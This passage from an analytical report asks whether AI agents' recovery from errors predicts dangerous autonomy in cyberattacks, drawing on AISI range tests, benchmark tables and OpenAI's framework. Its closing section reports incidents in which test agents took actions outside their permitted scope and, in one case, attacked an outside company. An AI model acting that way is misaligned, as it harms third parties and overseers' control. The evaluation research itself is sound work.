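This is the closest that any reported cyber range result has come so far to the diagnosis in the failed installation example, where the agent listed possible causes and ran checks that could tell them apart. ParaRecover and CTFExplorer give no credit for choosing such a check, and a count of completed steps wouldn't show that the agent had chosen one.

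The repaired tools are the most direct evidence of recovery. To repair a tool, an agent has to realise that the fault is in the tool, not the target. Some agents in the ProjectDiscovery study failed to do so, one of them over a formatting error. The Astra models evidently overcame some problems of this kind, although it is unclear how serious the faults were or how many attempts each repair took.

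The hypotheses are harder to classify. A hypothesis about why the last action failed is a diagnosis, but one about how a service works is part of exploring the target, and an agent can form it before anything has gone wrong. The two overlap on a range like this because a failed experiment is often the best clue to how the service behaves. Still, an agent could be very good at investigating a target and slow to suspect its own mistakes.

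AISI's statement describes kinds of behaviour but gives no numbers. It doesn't include how many hypotheses the models formed, how many they dropped after a failed test, or how often they repeated an action that had already failed, so it can't be compared with DeployBench's counts of how agents responded to failed commands. It also doesn't specify whether the models tested rival explanations side by side or one at a time. It shows that these models sometimes behaved as described, but not that they usually did.

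There is also more than one possible reason why AISI hadn't seen this behaviour before, since the range and the models were both new. An agent has little reason to do original research on a network with a planted weakness, so earlier models may have partly had this ability but no need to use it. Testing the Astra models on an older range would help separate the two explanations. If they did the same kind of research even where a known method would work, the change would be mostly in the models.

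The test conditions may also have encouraged toolmaking. Thesis9 notes that the models had no internet access at any point. An agent that lacked a tool couldn't download it, so it had to write one or adapt something already on the machine. Doing so still takes skill, but the mere presence of homemade tools is less surprising under these conditions.

It is also hard to tell whether careful experiments led to the Astra models' success, because both models solved every run they completed, leaving no failed runs to compare. DeployBench could make that comparison, and found that agents inspected more often in successful runs. The experiments may explain the Astra models' success, or the models may have succeeded mostly because of their knowledge of computer systems. AISI reports that the research drew on network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography, all fields in which knowing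 more would help a great deal.

### The limits of the test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the models behave in public use. It also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone wanting broader access. Switching off the safeguards helps measure ability because it makes refusals a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. In AISI's earlier transcripts, one model's repeated refusals could have been mistaken for persistent failure.

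The range had automated protection on its machines but, like The Last Ones, no active defenders, so the agent lost only time and tokens when an experiment failed. If each failed experiment on a defended network had a 2% chance of alerting someone, an agent with 100 failed experiments would go unnoticed only 13% of the time.

A setup error also made the task easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over any outer machines. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold in the network. The test therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. The error weakens the observation about hypotheses and experiments less, because that observation concerns the hardened services, which the models still had to defeat. AISI plans to test the two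 starting points separately in the next version of the range.

The network also differed from most real ones in other ways. It was small and had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly with the virtual machines, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.

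Zero Energy counted a run as solved once the agent had the control it was after, regardless of what it had changed or broken on the way. Recovery here therefore only means getting past an obstacle and finishing. It does not include correction in SecondChance's sense, which requires an agent to undo the effect of its mistake.

Some of these limits make the models look more capable than they would be against a real company, but the test may also understate what they can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them.

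### What the difference between models can show

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed a range that its successors always solved. The models differ in many ways, so better recovery may not fully explain the gap, although what AISI saw the newer models do suggests it played a part. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how broad the differences are by comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on two demanding sets of tasks. In FrontierCyber, a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In CyScenarioBench, it must carry out a full attack and recover from failures along the way.

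| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra's success rate on CyScenarioBench slightly more than doubled. It rose by a similar factor on the medium and hard FrontierCyber tasks, and more than quadrupled on the easy ones. If the model had improved mainly at recovery, its gain on CyScenarioBench should stand out from the others. This isn't a clean test, since finding an unknown flaw also involves many failed attempts. Still, it suggests that GPT-6 Astra is better at cyber tasks in general, and a model with more skill and knowledge will make fewer mistakes that it needs to recover from.

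GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero may also exaggerate the gap. AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A model can also get past most of the obstacles in a long attack and still rarely finish it, as on The Last Ones.

The comparison does support the more modest claim that the Astra models' recovery was good enough for this range, at least without defenders. Nobody had shown them a way in, and their median runs lasted many hours, so they almost certainly had to recover from failed attempts many times. Finding out how much of their lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from recovery would take something like the SecondChance design, in which different models continue from the same mistake.

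The two Astra models are closer to each other, but here too recovery is only one possible explanation for the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost 61% less per solve. It may have abandoned bad ideas sooner or fixed its tools in fewer attempts, but it may also have started with better ideas or produced text faster. Cost depends on each model's token price as well as how many tokens it used.

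Differences between runs of one model are easier to interpret because its knowledge and skill stay the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost more than three times as much as its cheapest reported run, on the same network with the same goal. Part of that spread must come from luck in which idea the agent tried first, and the rest probably from how long it took to notice that an idea was wrong or a tool was broken. The transcripts could separate the two, since a lucky run would contain few failures, while a run with quick recovery would contain many that the agent soon diagnosed and recovered from.

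## Does recovery predict dangerous autonomy better than first-attempt success?

Dangerous autonomy here means the ability to complete a harmful multi-step task without human help. Any agent that carries out a long attack will fail at some steps, so its ability to recover might reveal more about the danger it poses than its success on ordinary tests. A testable version of this claim is that, among models with equal first-attempt success, those that recover better complete more harmful multi-step tasks. It would be false if recovery rates made no difference to how many such tasks these models completed.

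First-attempt success has to be measured on tasks other than the harmful ones. On the harmful tasks, it is the share a model completes in a single run, so models with equal scores have completed equally many, and recovery can't predict any difference between them. The claim is therefore about forecasting, for example using short or harmless tests to predict how a model would do in a long attack that nobody has tried.

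No published study appears to have tested the claim across models on harmful tasks.

### The nearest test

The closest evidence comes from everyday computer work. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, six agents resumed their own failed runs in MyPCBench, a simulated personal workspace. The study also reports each agent's results from a clean start on MyPCBench and two other benchmarks, Odysseys (long web tasks) and WeaveBench (tasks that mix desktop applications with the command line). The WeaveBench figures are overall scores, and the rest are success rates.

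| Model | First-attempt success, MyPCBench | Recovery, MyPCBench | Odysseys | WeaveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 21.7% | 82.1% | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 81.7% | 56.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 12.0% | 77.9% | 43.2 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 32.2% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 0.4% | 24.1% | 6.8 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 0.4% | 18.9% | 5.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 have first-attempt scores only two points apart, but Claude recovered twice as often. Claude also did better on both of the other benchmarks, by 4 points on Odysseys and 13 on WeaveBench. This mildly supports the claim that recovery is the better predictor, but it is only one pair of models, and they differ in much besides recovery.

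Across all six models, recovery was no better a predictor than first-attempt success. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order. The correlations calculated from the table are 1.00 with Odysseys and 0.94 with WeaveBench for first-attempt success on MyPCBench, and 0.89 and 0.94 for recovery. These small differences come from one or two pairs of adjacent models swapping ranks. The two predictors have a rank correlation of 0.89 with each other, so they are hard to distinguish with only six models.

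Training can separate recovery from first-attempt success. Hu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 8,577 successful repairs and had it take over Kimi-K3's failed runs. It recovered in 14.9% of cases, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3 itself. That is a difference of five cases out of 175, so the two models were about equally good at repairing these runs. Yet from a clean start, the trained model completed only 24.5% of the MyPCBench tasks, compared with 66.9% for Kimi-K3, and it scored less than half as high as Kimi-K3 on each of the other benchmarks. Similar recovery rates therefore don't imply similar ability to finish tasks. This result doesn't refute the claim, which concerns models with equal first-attempt success, but it does count against using recovery as a substitute for first-attempt success.

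### The case for the claim

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple model of how recovery affects long runs. An agent's work is either clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, clean work becomes contaminated with probability q. If the work is already contaminated, at each step the agent repairs it with probability r, and it fails permanently with probability b.

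With the paper's illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, an agent that repairs an error with probability 0.05 per step has a 31% chance of getting through 100 steps without a fatal failure. Raising the repair probability to 0.5 per step raises that chance to 77%. The paper concludes that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate.

But in the same model, avoiding errors helps about as much as recovering from them. At r = 0.2, the agent survives 100 steps 59% of the time. Doubling r raises that to 73%, and halving q raises it to 76%. The model therefore gives good reason to expect recovery to matter on long tasks, but not to expect it to matter more than avoiding errors.

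Success on short cyber tasks can be a poor guide to success on long ones. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded about 80% of the time on short tasks in vulnerability research and simulated network attacks, but completed none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Irregular attributes this to the model not reliably ordering its steps and adapting over a long interaction, not to a lack of techniques.

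Similar evidence comes from *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), which examines 200 failed runs by five systems. It separates failures that better tools might fix from those in which the agent had adequate tools and knowledge but approached the task badly. On a practice network where an attack takes 5 to 10 linked steps, 79% of the failures persisted regardless of the tools. Agents often committed to one line of attack too early and missed easier ones, or completed individual stages but failed to connect them.

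Some of these failures involve poor diagnosis. In a small set of stalled runs by an older system, *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) found that the agent was limited mainly by how it chose and stuck to a hypothesis, rather than by whether it kept earlier evidence. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that diagnosing failures is as important as planning in long attacks, because systems that reviewed their failures in more elaborate ways did better. But those systems also differed in other ways, and most of the differences were in the harness, so comparing them provides little evidence about differences between models.

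More basically, reading failed runs can show that agents fail because they don't recover, but it can't test the claim that models that recover better complete more attacks. Duan and colleagues report that recovering from every error in ReInBench is linked to finishing the task, but they also compare runs, not models. METR attributes part of the growth in time horizons to better adaptation to mistakes, but it has not measured how large that part is.

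### The case against it

General ability may drive both measures. A model that understands computer systems well will make fewer mistakes and find their causes more easily. Recovery and success at attacks would then rise together even if recovery tests added no information beyond first-attempt scores. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports a close match between the two rankings, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

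However, greater overall ability does not improve every skill equally. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, 2026) traced the failures of penetration-testing systems to nine root causes and found that switching to a stronger underlying model brought uneven improvements. Even the best combination of system and model solved only half the tasks within three attempts. Two models with similar overall scores may therefore fail for different reasons, so a separate measure of recovery could be useful.

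First-attempt success on a long task already includes recovery, as the failed commands in DeployBench's successful runs showed. The closer a test is to the attack evaluators worry about, the less a separate recovery score can add. It could add most where first-attempt success is measured on short tasks with few chances to recover, or where first-attempt scores no longer distinguish models, as with the two Astra models on Zero Energy.

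A recovery rate can also rank models wrongly. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) points out that a model that makes fewer mistakes may have only the harder ones left to recover from. Suppose model A makes eight easy errors and two hard ones, and fixes just the easy ones. Model B avoids the easy errors, makes the same two hard ones and fixes one of them. A's recovery rate is 80% and B's is 50%, but B makes fewer errors and leaves fewer unfixed. The same problem affects the comparison in the table above, because each model resumed its own failures. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-5.5's remaining errors were harder than Claude's, so GPT-5.5's slightly lower recovery rate doesn't show that it is worse at recovering.

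SecondChance avoids this problem by giving every model the same error. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* uses a version of this approach, inserting the same rejected call after the same four actions and leaving each model the same remaining budget. But it tested only one type of error in one family of tasks, and a model's response to one rejected call is a narrow basis for predicting how it would handle a long attack.

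One set of results in *LH-Bench* (2026), where three agents turned visual designs into working websites, was the opposite of what a recovery score would predict.

| Agent | Errors per run | Errors recovered | Runs in which the site was deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 8.0 | 74.0% | 21 of 34 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 4.8 | 71.1% | 27 of 32 |
| Gemini CLI (3.1 Pro) | 5.5 | 63.6% | 30 of 30 |

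Recovery rate alone would have ranked these three agents in the wrong order for number of sites deployed. The agent with the highest recovery rate deployed the fewest sites, and the one with the lowest rate deployed them all. However, three agents are too few to establish a trend, and a deployed site isn't necessarily a good one. The agents also used different harnesses, which behaved differently. Codex, for example, seldom previewed its work.

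Recovery on short tasks also does not necessarily carry over to long ones. *SkillHorizon* (2026) measured how often five models fixed a failed goal within a few further checks. With up to seven checks, the average was 87.9% for a small workload and 73.0% for one about sixteen times as large. The drop ranged from 8.4 percentage points for a Grok model to 22.0 for a GPT model, so two models could switch ranks as the work gets longer. Any forecast for a multi-day attack would require extrapolating far beyond these workloads.

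### Why recovery may not transfer between everyday and cyber tasks

Recovery depends on what an agent learns from a failure. The agents in *LH-Bench* made 590 errors. They recovered from more than 85% of those that came with precise feedback, such as a compiler's report of a syntax or type error, but from only 17% of those with ambiguous signals about configuration. *ASIWorld* (2026), which placed agents in a survival game, found a similar contrast. Most agents eventually got past explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse at remembering the later parts of a long job when no error message prompted them.

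Many cyber tasks provide a lot of such feedback. A system accepts or refuses a login, a program crashes or keeps running, and a checker rejects a wrong flag. An agent that attacks a system can often tell that an attempt has failed, even if it doesn't know why. An agent that changes the wrong customer's account, however, gets a success message. A model could therefore recover well in a cyber test and still leave most silent everyday errors in place. The models in SecondChance rarely corrected silent errors without help, but that doesn't show that they would seldom recover during an attack.

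Attacks also have silent errors. An action that alerts a defender may still return the result the agent expected, and the agent may discover its mistake only when it loses access, if at all. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so they leave out much of this kind of error. A recovery rate from such a range is probably more informative about attacks on poorly monitored networks than on well-defended ones.

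### What OpenAI's Critical threshold measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

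Both conditions concern what the model can achieve, however many mistakes it makes on the way, and neither mentions recovery. The framework also has a research category, Long-range Autonomy, for models that can carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Its definition doesn't mention recovery either.

Recovery is still relevant because an agent acting autonomously has no human to help it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in most vulnerability research with agents, a person steers the agent away from dead ends. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, the experts could supervise for safety and check the results but could not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research. Astra, which could use up to 64 sub-agents, produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. It must have abandoned or repaired many unsuccessful attempts,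 but OpenAI does not report how many or how it did so.

The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. This is evidence that the model can adapt when its first solution is no longer enough. It is weak evidence about whether the model can diagnose a failure, since people found the problem and told it what to do next.

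OpenAI's automated tests also measure outcomes, and in some, a model that recovers poorly can still succeed on a fresh attempt. On one test of analysing software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks at least once in four independent runs, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test combined the progress made in five attempts at each flaw. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. This would appear in a log as a failure followed by a successful change of approach, but OpenAI treats it as a sign that the model may have remembered the answer from its training data.

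Leaving recovery out of the threshold is reasonable. An attack does the same damage whether the agent made no mistakes or repaired fifty, and a rule based on recovery could miss a model that rarely needs it. A recovery measure would be more useful as an early warning for a model that has the necessary skills but can't yet combine them, and only if the predictive claim is true. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced changes to the framework. It describes plans for monitoring, alignment and security, but doesn't mention measuring recovery.

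### GPT-6 Astra's results from Irregular

OpenAI's system card includes Irregular's tests of Astra as evidence, and they show that detailed data on outcomes can leave recovery unmeasured. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. The table compares average success rates on Irregular's short tasks with those on CyScenarioBench. It also includes earlier results for GPT-5.2-Codex, which Irregular published separately, and the tasks may have changed in between.

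| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 79% | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 49% | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios: CyScenarioBench | 0% | 27% | 59% |

Success on the short tasks ranks the three models in the same order as success on the long scenarios, but it is much worse at predicting the size of the differences. On two kinds of short task, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded roughly four times in five and Astra succeeded every time, yet GPT-5.2-Codex solved no scenarios and Astra failed 41% of its attempts at them.

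Poor recovery or poor evasion might explain those remaining failures. Astra succeeded on only about half of the evasion tasks, barely more than the two earlier models. According to Irregular, the scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to an attacker's actions, so an agent that attracts attention could fail even if it deals well with every error it notices.

Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6. Astra was also more reliable on the scenarios it could solve. With each scenario weighted equally, it succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at those scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 45% of its attempts at the ones it could solve. Better recovery could have contributed to both improvements, but so could greater knowledge or better planning.

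Irregular records problems such as dead-end plans and inadequate troubleshooting in CyScenarioBench, but it describes its measurement of how errors accumulate as coarse-grained. Its published results for Astra contain only success rates, not how many errors each model made or what share it repaired. Astra's successful runs also cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token, but an agent can save tokens by avoiding mistakes as well as by repairing them quickly. The results are strong evidence that Astra is more dangerous in the wrong hands, but they don't show whether recovery is the reason.

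### Persistence as a matter of conduct

All of this concerns what an agent can do when someone asks it to attack and removes its safeguards. In a statement on outside cyber tests, OpenAI (2026) says that such configurations measure underlying capability, not how its models ordinarily behave. A recovery score does not measure whether an agent will do something harmful that nobody asked for.

Recovery and dangerous autonomy are easiest to confuse when an agent persists after a failure. The agent can look for another permitted route, stop and report the problem, or take a route it has no permission to use. A test that checks only whether the agent reached its goal may count the unauthorized route as a success and will count an honest report as a failure. ToolMaze is an exception, because the right response in some of its tasks is to stop and report the problem.

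Two events in July 2026 show why the difference matters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI test agents, many of them assigned impossible tasks, attacked an outside company.

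AISI lists persistent pursuit of a goal among the causes of what happened in its own test. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led agents to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. That belief gave them a good reason to stop, so continuing was a matter of conduct, regardless of their skill at diagnosis. Seemingly impossible tasks don't explain every case, since in some runs the agent went outside the scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

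Better recovery could make an agent more or less likely to take forbidden actions. An agent that finds a permitted way past an obstacle has less reason to look for a forbidden one, but an agent that is hard to stop may also do more damage once it breaks a rule. OpenAI's framework includes both "ability and propensity" in its description of models that undermine their safeguards, but its Critical cyber threshold covers only ability. Two models with equal cyber ability would therefore receive the same rating under that threshold, even if only one of them stopped when it ran out of permitted options.
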